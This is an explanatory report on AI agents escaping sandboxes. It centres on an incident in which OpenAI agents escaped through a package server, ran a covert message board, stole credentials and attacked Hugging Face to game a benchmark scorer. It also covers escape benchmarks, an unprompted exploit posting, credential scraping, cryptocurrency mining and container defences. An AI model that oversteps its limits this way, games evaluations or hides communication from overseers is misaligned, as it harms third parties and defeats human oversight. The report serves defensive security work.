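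OpenAI's agents targeted evaluation answers at Hugging Face. The only customer content Hugging Face identified as affected was five datasets that appeared to relate to benchmark challenges and their solutions. If answers like these spread, later models may learn them in training, and the developer will overestimate what those models can do by themselves.

Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, on the day it was announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and had limited access to about 40 companies that would use it for defence. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group combined this person's access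 with a guess at the model's location. The guess was based on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The claim that the group gained access is well supported. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a Californian government bulletin, adds that Anthropic reported revoking the access and had no other concerns of this kind. How the group got in is less certain, because the explanation comes only from Bloomberg's reporting. If it is right, the contractor had more access than the job required, and Anthropic or its vendor relied partly on nobody knowing the address.

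Some of the coverage made the incident sound worse than it was. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, and "leaked" is misleading because the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach the model, it had "already been breached by China", but that doesn't follow. He made a more useful point about access, which is that forty companies probably meant thousands of people, any of whom could make a mistake.

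### The CyberGym application on Modal

In July 2026 a poorly protected AI test system became a base for attacking somebody else. The system was an application set up by a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out cloud computers, including sandboxes for running untrusted code. The application was labelled CyberGym, the name of a cybersecurity benchmark related to ExploitGym, and it compiled and ran any code sent to it. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* confirms that it did so at a public address with no login, and that Modal's sandboxes are never open in this way by default.

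OpenAI's agents had escaped from their own test environment and attacked this application from outside. According to the times in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were running commands there with full administrator rights on 9 July, 93 minutes after the first action that Hugging Face could recover. The agents then launched their attack on Hugging Face from the application. OpenAI reports that they also used it as a relay to query other services with credentials they had found and to send back results through public text-sharing sites. They used stolen credentials to enroll the application in Hugging Face's private network, which got them past protections around the company's code.

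Early reports were wrong or unclear about whose system this was. Fortune (2026) described Modal as the second company affected, though Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the security gap was in the customer's code. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who tied the application to the CyberGym project. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its own account the next day, saying that an unknown third party had deployed the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had an endpoint the original software doesn't have.

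Modal and OpenAI's report both say that Modal's isolation held. The agents stayed inside the customer's container and didn't affect Modal's other customers. But isolation didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents could attack the company without leaving the container. They needed a computer that would run their commands and send traffic to the internet, and the container did both. Requiring a login would have kept them out, and tight limits on outbound traffic would have made the container nearly useless as a relay even after they got in. Modal recommends both measures for anything its customers expose to the public.

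### The argument that test systems are disposable

A break-in to a test system sometimes matters less because nobody depends on the system and the team can replace it the same day. When Dell confirmed a breach of an environment it uses to demonstrate products, it said the data there was mostly synthetic or public, according to IT Brew. After Pentera gained full administrative control of one of Palo Alto Networks' cloud accounts, Palo Alto Networks said the account was isolated, used only for training and held nothing sensitive. Only the companies can vouch for these claims, but if they are accurate, the damage was small because somebody had kept valuable data and connections out beforehand.

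Keeping customer data out of a test environment doesn't fully protect that data, because an attacker may find credentials there that help unlock it elsewhere. In August 2022 a hacker used an employee's laptop to enter the development environment of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the hacker took no personal data there but did take encrypted company credentials that could open the backup database if decrypted. Deleting the development environment afterward would not have removed the hacker's copy of the credentials. A second attack, on a senior engineer's personal laptop, supplied the decryption keys. The Record reports that the intrusion compromised the personal information of up to 1.6 million British users. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined the company's British subsidiary £1,228,283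 in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

The CyberGym application's owner could have deleted it at any time and perhaps lost nothing, but Hugging Face suffered the damage. Disposable systems are also often left in place, as Microsoft's test tenant was. John Pettit, technology chief at the consultancy Promevo, told IT Brew that a public server with an organisation's credentials and connections to its data or internal systems is "not a test system". He gives any test environment that holds company data the same protection as production, including regular password changes, restricted access and monitoring by a security team.

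## How a sandbox separates code from its host, and how the separation breaks

Containment can fail in four ways. An agent may exploit a flaw in the software that separates it from the host machine. It may misuse a permitted channel, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they got out through the internal package store. The barrier may be missing because nobody disconnected a machine that people believed was offline. Or the testers may have left an opening on purpose, for instance to let the agent download tools, and misjudged what the agent could do with it.

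The remedies differ, because a stronger virtual machine doesn't help if the operators forgot to cut the internet connection, and a careful network policy won't contain an agent that has taken over the machine enforcing it. Some cases are hard to classify. If a tester mistakenly gives a container administrative control of its host, an agent that gets out has broken through the barrier, but the barrier was already flawed. Researchers usually count these cases as escapes, because the agent still has to find the flaw and exploit it.

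How hard the barrier is to break depends mostly on how much the confined code still shares with the host.

### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A program must use a system call to have the kernel open a file, send a message or start another program. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls.

In a plain container, such as a Docker container, three features of the host's kernel provide most of the separation. Namespaces limit which parts of the machine a program in the container can see. When the program lists the running processes, it sees only the container's, and when it opens a file, the kernel looks in the container's own set of files. Control groups cap the memory and processor time the container can use, so that a runaway program doesn't take what other programs on the host need. System-call filters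 reject requests to the kernel that the container shouldn't need to make, such as loading new code into the kernel.

But every system call that the filter allows runs some of the shared kernel's code. An attacker who uses a flaw in that code to take over the kernel also controls the namespaces and filters, so one flaw can expose the host and every other container on it. In return, programs in a container run almost as fast as they would outside it, because they run directly on the processor and use the real kernel.

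*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that much open-source agent software relies on plain containers for performance and compatibility. It also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not consider a container alone a strong security boundary and recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it.

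Many containers are weaker still because they are misconfigured. A developer may give a container nearly all the host administrator's privileges because one tool inside it needed one of them, or share a folder that holds the host's settings, which lets the container change how the host behaves. A developer may also give a container access to Docker's control interface, which lets it start a new container with no restrictions. Correct settings would prevent all of these mistakes, since none involves a flaw in the software.

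Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the confined code and the host's kernel. This second kernel is a user-space kernel, meaning that it runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the confined code's system calls itself and uses the host's kernel only for a small set of operations. For example, if the confined code sends a malformed packet that would trigger a flaw in Linux's networking code, gVisor by default processes the packet with its own networking code, so the Linux flaw does no harm. gVisor can have flaws too, but an attacker who takes it over controls only a restricted process on the host and usually needs a second flaw to get further.

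gVisor slows some programs more than others. A long calculation makes few system calls and runs at nearly full speed, while a program that opens thousands of small files can slow down a lot. Some programs don't run at all, because gVisor doesn't support every feature of Linux.

An agent that exploits a Linux flaw in a virtual machine gains control of only that machine's kernel, and it must still get through the hypervisor or the software around it. That software includes programs on the host that imitate a network card, disk and screen, since a virtual machine usually has no real ones, and these programs process whatever the confined code sends. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a useful virtual machine has to share something with its host, since people want to see its screen, move files in and out, and usually connect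 it to a network. A flaw in any of these shared parts can expose the host and any other virtual machines on it.

Modern processors run a virtual machine's calculations at nearly full speed. The overhead is mainly slower disk and network access, the memory a second operating system occupies, and the time the virtual machine takes to start.

A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the optional parts removed. The best known is Firecracker, which Amazon built to run large numbers of customers' short programs. It imitates only a handful of devices, which gives an attacker less code to search for flaws, and it starts in a fraction of a second, which avoids much of the usual overhead of a virtual machine. It still depends on the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and a flaw there can expose the host.

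### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape from containers. An agent passes the test by escaping its container and retrieving a flag. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities and placed the flag in the virtual machine, so an agent that retrieves it is still confined.

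The benchmark has 18 tasks at three layers of the software that runs containers.

| Layer | What it does | Tasks | Examples of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Manages containers across many machines | 4 | An account with too many permissions |
| Runtime | Creates and runs each container | 8 | Excessive privileges, an exposed control interface, outdated software |
| Kernel | Carries out the container's system calls | 6 | An unpatched flaw |

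Each task contains a known weakness that the researchers planted, and they checked that a reference solution works. The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there. The researchers tell it that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness to look for. A security expert rated the tasks from 1, an obvious mistake that a specialist could exploit in under 10 minutes, to 5, a sophisticated attack that would take an hour or two. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two points of each other.

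For the first results, nine models attempted each task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, typically a little shorter than a word) per run. The large models did well at difficulties 1 and 2, which cover the common configuration mistakes. At difficulty 3, the best two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each escaped in 40% of their runs. No model solved any task at difficulty 4 or 5. Many runs cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

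Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so a model's failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a sandbox is safe. The researchers also told two models which weakness each task contained. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, which suggests that finding the weakness was a large part of what made those tasks hard for it. GPT-5 hardly benefited, except at very small budgets.

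Some of the low scores probably reflect refusal as much as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also used refusal language in about 46% of its runs, often asking for proof of authorisation, and it stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures. A sandbox chosen on the basis of the 27% figure could therefore fail to contain a version of the model with less safety training.

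Within two months of publication, the results were out of date. The researchers tested several newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The benchmark therefore had no tasks left that were too hard for the best model. Opus 4.5, released less than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had escaped in about half of its runs. Part of the improvement must come from the larger budget, so the two results aren't a clean comparison of the models.

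Each of the newer models made 90 runs. The failures had an unexpected cause:

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the agent crashed the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 runs, and in the other 14 it broke its own environment while trying. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. That makes sense for measuring escapes, but a crash can still do damage. In 18 runs across the newer models, the agent made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. On a shared server with plain containers, the same attack could stop everyone else's work.

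While the benchmark was still in development, models also found four escape routes that its builders hadn't intended. Two used the well-known default password and key that came with the software managing the virtual machines. The container could reach the virtual machine over an internal network, so the models logged in without breaking the container's isolation. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was about. The researchers had chosen old kernels because each contained a particular flaw, but old kernels tend to contain several. The researchers closed the routes by turning off password logins, replacing the default key, and removing a kernel feature and a privilege that the tasks didn't need.

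UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* concludes from this experience that container setups can easily have gaps "even when designed by security-conscious teams". The logins are the more worrying examples because no improvement to the container would have stopped them. Either unique credentials or a block on the connection between the container and the machine it runs on would have.

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out several things that matter in practice. It uses a fixed set of known flaws, with no zero-days, so that scores are comparable. Nobody monitors the agent live, so it does not have to avoid detection. The benchmark also excludes hypervisor escapes, attacks on the processor hardware, and social engineering of staff. A high score therefore means that an agent can usually escape a container that has a flaw. Estimating the risk to a particular test also requires knowing how likely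 its container is to have a flaw and whether the agent could escape the virtual machine around it.

### Escapes outside the benchmark

The best-known early case happened by accident in 2024, when OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training it gave the released model. The model's task was to break into a program in another container and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, but a bug had kept that container from starting. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the model scanned the network for the container and found the Docker control interface of the machine running the evaluation, which was reachable because of a configuration mistake. The model used the interface to look for the fault. When it couldn't repair the container, it started a new copy that printed the flag.

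The model hadn't exploited any flaw in Docker, and SandboxEscapeBench gives an exposed Docker interface its lowest difficulty rating. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and said its infrastructure remained secure because its security didn't depend on the container or the virtual machine. OpenAI also saw elements of power-seeking in the episode, since the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. A person asked to fix a broken server might well have done much the same. For containment, though, the agent's intentions matter little, because a merely persistent agent finds the same open interface as a malicious one.

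Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that drew attention in April 2026. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The sandbox could reach only a few chosen services. The model developed a multi-step attack, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its attack on several public but hard-to-find websites.

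The model did not fully escape. Anthropic kept its weights on a separate system with stronger protection, and the model didn't show that it could reach them or any of the company's internal services. Since the model was told to escape, the test is evidence of its abilities but not of what it would choose to do. The posts are more troubling, because nobody had asked for them and they could have helped others attack the same kind of sandbox.

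Anthropic also saw earlier versions of Mythos Preview get around restrictions during ordinary work. In several cases, they found credentials in the memory of running programs, including some for messaging services and the company's source code repository. Anthropic had deliberately withheld access to these resources. The company believes the models were trying to finish their tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal, and it reports that the final version behaves much better.

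Outside testers reported that an early version of Mythos Preview could escape a sandbox by exploiting known flaws and configuration mistakes, but that it found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. However, its results were still improving at the highest budget they tried.

By August, a newer model had found new flaws in virtual machines, a stronger kind of sandbox. The Trail of Bits researcher asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a flag on the host. After about an hour, the host froze. The agent had written its own attack on a kernel flaw that had been disclosed a few weeks earlier and had no public attack. The researcher counts this as the first of three escapes, though the agent only crashed the host.

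The other two were real escapes. After the researcher updated the kernel, the agent escaped by combining two flaws in the library that connected the virtual machine to the network. Both flaws were already public, and the library's developers had fixed one without labelling it a security problem, but the researcher's Linux distribution still included an old version. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code and removed unneeded features. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and got out by combining three zero-days with one flaw that was fixed in the newest Linux but not in the researcher's distribution.

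The experiment gave the agent some advantages. The agent program ran on the host and connected into the virtual machine, so it may have learned more about the host than a confined agent could. The researcher had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the agent couldn't reliably use this. But installing every available update would not have removed the three zero-days, so the result is hard to blame on poor maintenance.

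Reducing what the virtual machine shared helped. The agent found another flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's screen, but couldn't use it because the researcher had started the machine without a display. The agent also failed to escape from Firecracker, though it froze the host using kernel flaws that were already fixed in the newest version of Linux. The researcher thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. One failed attempt is weak evidence that Firecracker is safe, but it is a reason to prefer Firecracker to an ordinary virtual machine.

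OpenAI has since reported similar results from its own systems. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of agents that OpenAI used to attack its containment. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that these agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details, which a confined agent wouldn't normally have. OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators cautioned that they hadn't verified all the fixes.

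OpenAI's agents also found a way to communicate with each other through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent could change what was in the cache, and another could detect the change by timing how long data took to load. This works because virtual machines on the same computer may share a processor even when they share no files or network. OpenAI responded by adding checks to its monitoring for models that try to collaborate.

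OpenAI now combines restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines and network controls, so that an agent that exploits a flaw in one layer still has to get through the others. Layers help less against an agent that can chain four flaws together, but each one adds work for the agent, and failed attempts can cause crashes that give operators a chance to notice.

### Airlock

Another approach is to assume that the agent will take over its virtual machine, and move the controls outside it. Many agent systems have a supervisor, a program that decides which files and websites the agent may use and records what it does. If the agent can take over the supervisor as well, it can ignore the rules and alter the records. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) moves the supervisor into a second virtual machine.

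Both virtual machines use a feature of some new processors that protects their memory even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has one connection for files and one for messages, and both lead to the supervisor's machine, called the Airlock machine.

Suppose a user asks the agent to book a train ticket. The agent requests a connection to the railway's website, and the supervisor checks the address against a list the user approved. If the address is on the list, the supervisor records the request and opens the connection. The agent has only a fake password for the website, and the supervisor replaces it with the real one before forwarding the agent's message. An agent that has taken complete control of its own machine can send dishonest or malformed requests, but it can't open a connection itself or read the real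 password.

The supervisor's machine also sends its records to a ledger outside the computer. Adding an entry requires the right key, and nobody can change old entries. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. If an agent later broke into the supervisor's machine as well, it could add false records, but it could hide at most some file accesses and unencrypted requests from the few seconds before the break-in.

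The researchers timed an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks, each run six times in each configuration. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the supervisor and agent in one virtual machine and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, an increase of 7%. Adding the ledger raised this to 95.0 seconds, a further 4%. Airlock slowed bulk transfers between the agent and the supervisor by 51–70%, but this had little effect on total time because over 70% of that time was spent waiting for the model.

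The 7% is a rough figure. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Local processing time, which excludes waiting for the model and for remote services, rose by 33%. That figure is a better guide for work that rarely calls a model, such as compiling a large program. The researchers had to imitate the protected hardware on a small development board because no processor with the Arm technology they used was on sale. They expect lower overhead on the real hardware and leave versions for Intel and AMD processors to future work.

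Airlock still depends on the hardware, its firmware and the supervisor's machine being sound. The programs that receive the agent's file and network requests are a possible weak point, as emulated devices are in an ordinary virtual machine, though there are fewer of them. Timing attacks through shared hardware also remain possible. Airlock can restrict the agent to approved services, but it doesn't protect those services from misuse.

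## How agents reached the internet through a permitted service

An agent that can't break out of its sandbox can usually still contact a few services outside it, often including one that supplies software. Agents get software the same way programmers do. For example, a programmer who wants to draw a chart in Python uses an installer to download a charting library, and the several other libraries it needs, from a public collection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the rule that ExploitGym's developers set for their own tests. They let agents connect only to a short list of addresses, to install packages (bundles of ready-made code) and fetch the tools for building a browser engine.

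OpenAI's agents had to use the company's internal package server, which ran a commercial product called JFrog Artifactory. When an agent requests a package, such a server checks its cache of earlier downloads. If the package isn't there, the server downloads it from the public collection, keeps a copy and passes it to the agent. The path runs from the agent through its sandbox and the package server to the internet.

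The sandbox has no internet connection of its own, but it is connected to a package server that has one. A firewall around the sandbox can't distinguish a legitimate request for a package from an attack on the server, since both go to the same permitted address. Only the server's software restricts the agent to packages. If that software has a flaw that lets the agent choose what the server fetches, known as server-side request forgery, the agent can use the server to reach other websites.

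Other services can create the same problem. Some of OpenAI's research tasks used a web cache, which fetched web pages for agents under central rules. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper on the ROME model, describes a proxy in the system that the Chinese company Alibaba built to train it. The proxy receives each request that an agent's sandbox makes to the language model and forwards it, sometimes to an outside provider. Shared storage is a slower route. An agent without internet access can leave a request on a shared disk, and an agent in another test that has access can answer it.

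This design keeps agents away from thousands of outside addresses and lets tests continue when a public collection is down. But it also makes the package server the most useful target in the environment. OpenAI's package server was a large program built to distribute software, not to confine hostile users.

### The course of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Agents began misusing the package server well before July 2026. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using several Google Drive links, which it couldn't open without internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the material. It failed, but it wrote a file to the server in the process. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"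 Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login to the package server, and that login allowed them to write files.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly with information from the board. On the same day, agents using the web cache in an unrelated experiment found six access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Access tokens work like passwords for programs. The agents used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a small relay program, so a service meant for reading the web had also let them write to it.

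A month later, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a flaw in how the package server renewed logins to give the shared login administrator rights. They ran their own commands on the server for about a week, until the heavy activity made it unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new research tasks, blocked the functions with known flaws and limited the kinds of request that agents could make.

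Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached a public bug tracker on the internet after finding another unknown flaw in the package server.

The message board also returned that day, with agents writing their messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that agents could create these folders with only the permissions they needed to install packages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by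 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it got out through the package server instead. Agents also took over the unprotected CyberGym application that day and used it as their outside base.

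The next day, an agent found 14 more Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the platform, and posted them on the board. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this processing, which treated parts of the files as instructions. The agents first used these flaws to read credentials from a production machine and later to run commands on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

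METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, known as workers, and gained full control of at least one of the computers the workers ran on. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours.

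The damage to Hugging Face's users was small by comparison. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets and checked that its published software was clean. It later added that the only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries, according to a summary of its account reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

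The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 13 July they exploited another flaw in the package server and stole the key it used to sign administrators' logins. Six days later, a different research model found material from the earlier attacks in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read, recovered the key and made itself an administrator again. Agents then read 956 passwords and other secrets from a store OpenAI kept in the cloud. JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight flaws that OpenAI is credited with finding, according to Willison (2026).

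### Which barriers held, and why the others failed together

| Barrier | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine around the sandbox | Failed | Two agents gained full control of it |
| Block on direct internet connections | Held | Control of the virtual machine didn't let the agent change the block |
| Package server's limit to packages | Failed repeatedly | Unknown flaws let agents choose what it fetched |
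| Separation between test runs | Failed | Every run used the same server and could leave messages there |
| Hugging Face's user tokens | Failed | The tokens were already exposed online |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Failed | It ran instructions hidden in uploaded files |
| Isolation between Modal's customers | Held | The agents stayed inside one customer's container |

OpenAI's block on direct connections worked as configured, but it was of little use because the configuration allowed traffic to Artifactory, a server that could reach the internet. The network boundary in effect depended on Artifactory's security.

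The package server also connected runs that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. It gave the agents a way out, a place to talk and somewhere to store stolen credentials, so each discovery could help agents in other runs. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes all three one time in a million, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 0.1%. If the 1,200 agents share what they find, about 12 of them will make each discovery, and the attack is almost certain to succeed. Real discoveries aren't independent, but a tester who estimates the risk from a single agent in a single sandbox could still underestimate it by a very large factor.

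Fixing flaws one at a time is a poor strategy when thousands of capable agents are looking for the next one. OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July removed the flaws its engineers knew about. It worked against the old methods, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But every run could still contact a complicated program with internet access, and agents soon found another flaw in it.

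How far each agent got inside Hugging Face depended largely on the permissions of the credentials it found. One GPT-5.6 agent took over a worker whose credentials let it read information about that machine and little else, and the cluster rejected its broader requests. On another worker, the research model found a login that let it read the key to the company's cluster management tool, which gave it administrator-level access to one cluster. Both agents had broken into the same kind of machine. Its job was to open files from strangers, so ideally it would have held no credentials worth stealing.

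### Why the agents looked for a way out

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but others are probably impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program doesn't always let an attacker take control of it, and the benchmark's developers couldn't always tell which flaws would.

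An agent with an impossible task soon runs out of attempts if it can reason only briefly. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board.

Training had also rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test copy of a social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, for which it received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library from the library's outputs, and earned its reward by breaking into where the library was stored and copying it. When OpenAI later reviewed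 one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on.

OpenAI says it tries to fix broken training tasks but runs too many to be sure each one has a legitimate solution. An agent learns nothing from giving up on a broken task, but if it succeeds by breaking the rules, it learns that breaking them works. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were available, so the model may have been rewarded for using them. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to the unofficial board.

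OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could already produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If that is right, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

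*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats the question as open. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. METR also had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the commands it recovered. METR admits that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read these records. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test without doing what it required. METR reports that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

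OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which agents had turned to the package server when they were stuck on a spreadsheet and a protein file during ordinary training runs unrelated to hacking. The attack on Hugging Face was exceptional, but broken tasks are common in large collections, and developers deliberately train models to be persistent.

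### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

In an earlier case at Alibaba, which the press reported in March 2026, an agent called ROME took a simpler route. Its developers were using reinforcement learning to teach it to carry out long tasks with software tools. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which cites the developers' paper, ROME opened a reverse tunnel to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, although its task authorised neither action.

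A reverse tunnel starts as an ordinary outgoing connection. Once it is open, the machine at the other end can send traffic back through it. Firewalls often block connections from outside but allow those that start inside, so a reverse tunnel can give that machine access to a network that its owners think is closed.

The ROME agent connected directly to an outside address, so a firewall that allowed only approved destinations would have stopped the tunnel. It might also have made the mining pointless, since mining software normally needs a connection to deliver its results. But the network has to enforce the list of approved destinations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a check on the destinations recorded by an agent's tools would miss a tunnel that the agent opened with a shell command.

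A list of approved destinations would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the message board, because the package server was already on the list. A rule that let the agents only read from the server would have come closer to stopping them.

### A network design for agent sandboxes

The safest starting point is to block all outgoing traffic and then allow only the connections that a test needs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes sandboxes that can reach only the training system and a package proxy that requires a login. Many teams instead rely on proxy settings in the sandbox's software to confine the agent. The paper notes that these settings provide connectivity but do not contain the agent. An agent with a command line can ignore them and try to connect directly.

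The blocked addresses in *Arctic-SWE* include the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can collect temporary credentials. This address is easy to overlook because it isn't on the internet. Each sandbox tries to contact the service when it starts, and the run fails immediately if the service responds. This simple check can reveal a missing block before an agent finds it.

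*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system in which each sandbox has its own list of approved destinations. A Python task, for example, can be allowed to reach the Python package collection but not the JavaScript one. An operator can allow downloads while the agent's environment is being prepared and block them once the test begins. The developers say these controls mainly limit cheating and don't protect against an agent that attacks the kernel.

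For that reason, the network rules need at least two independent layers. OpenAI's new design has one set of controls at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox is still restricted by the second. Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock, which places the network controls in a separate virtual machine, would be one way to build the inner layer. But two layers add little if both allow traffic to the same vulnerable server. OpenAI now bars its high-risk tests from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly, and it removed Artifactory from the research environment.

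Agents must also be unable to change the rules that control network access. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of the company's infrastructure. A firewall gives little protection if an agent can obtain credentials to create another route into the network. OpenAI has since added controls to prevent this.

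Each run should have its own credentials, which should expire when the run ends and permit only what the task requires. If an agent misuses its credentials, the operator can identify the run and cancel its access without stopping other runs. The package server must also refuse requests without credentials. After OpenAI removed the shared login, agents found that the rebuilt server would issue them anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

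No two runs should be able to write to the same store. This is hard to ensure because reading from a cache changes it. If one agent's request for a package leaves a trace that another agent can see, the two can communicate without permission to upload anything. METR found that agents first noticed each other when they saw, in the server's cache, the addresses that others had fetched. A read-only rule is therefore enough only if the cache also hides each run's requests from the others.

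An operator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the packages in advance, copying them to a server with no internet connection, and giving each run its own disposable copy of that server. An agent that exploits a flaw in its copy then controls a machine that has no internet connection and that other runs can't access. This takes more storage and preparation, and some runs will fail because somebody forgot a package, but a failed installation does much less harm than an intrusion at another company.

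### Packages, browsing and realistic tests

One objection to blocking package installs and web searches is that programmers regularly use both, so the test is unrealistic and the agent may score too low. If the test is meant to measure the most a model can do, a score that is too low could lead the developer to release the model with weak safeguards.

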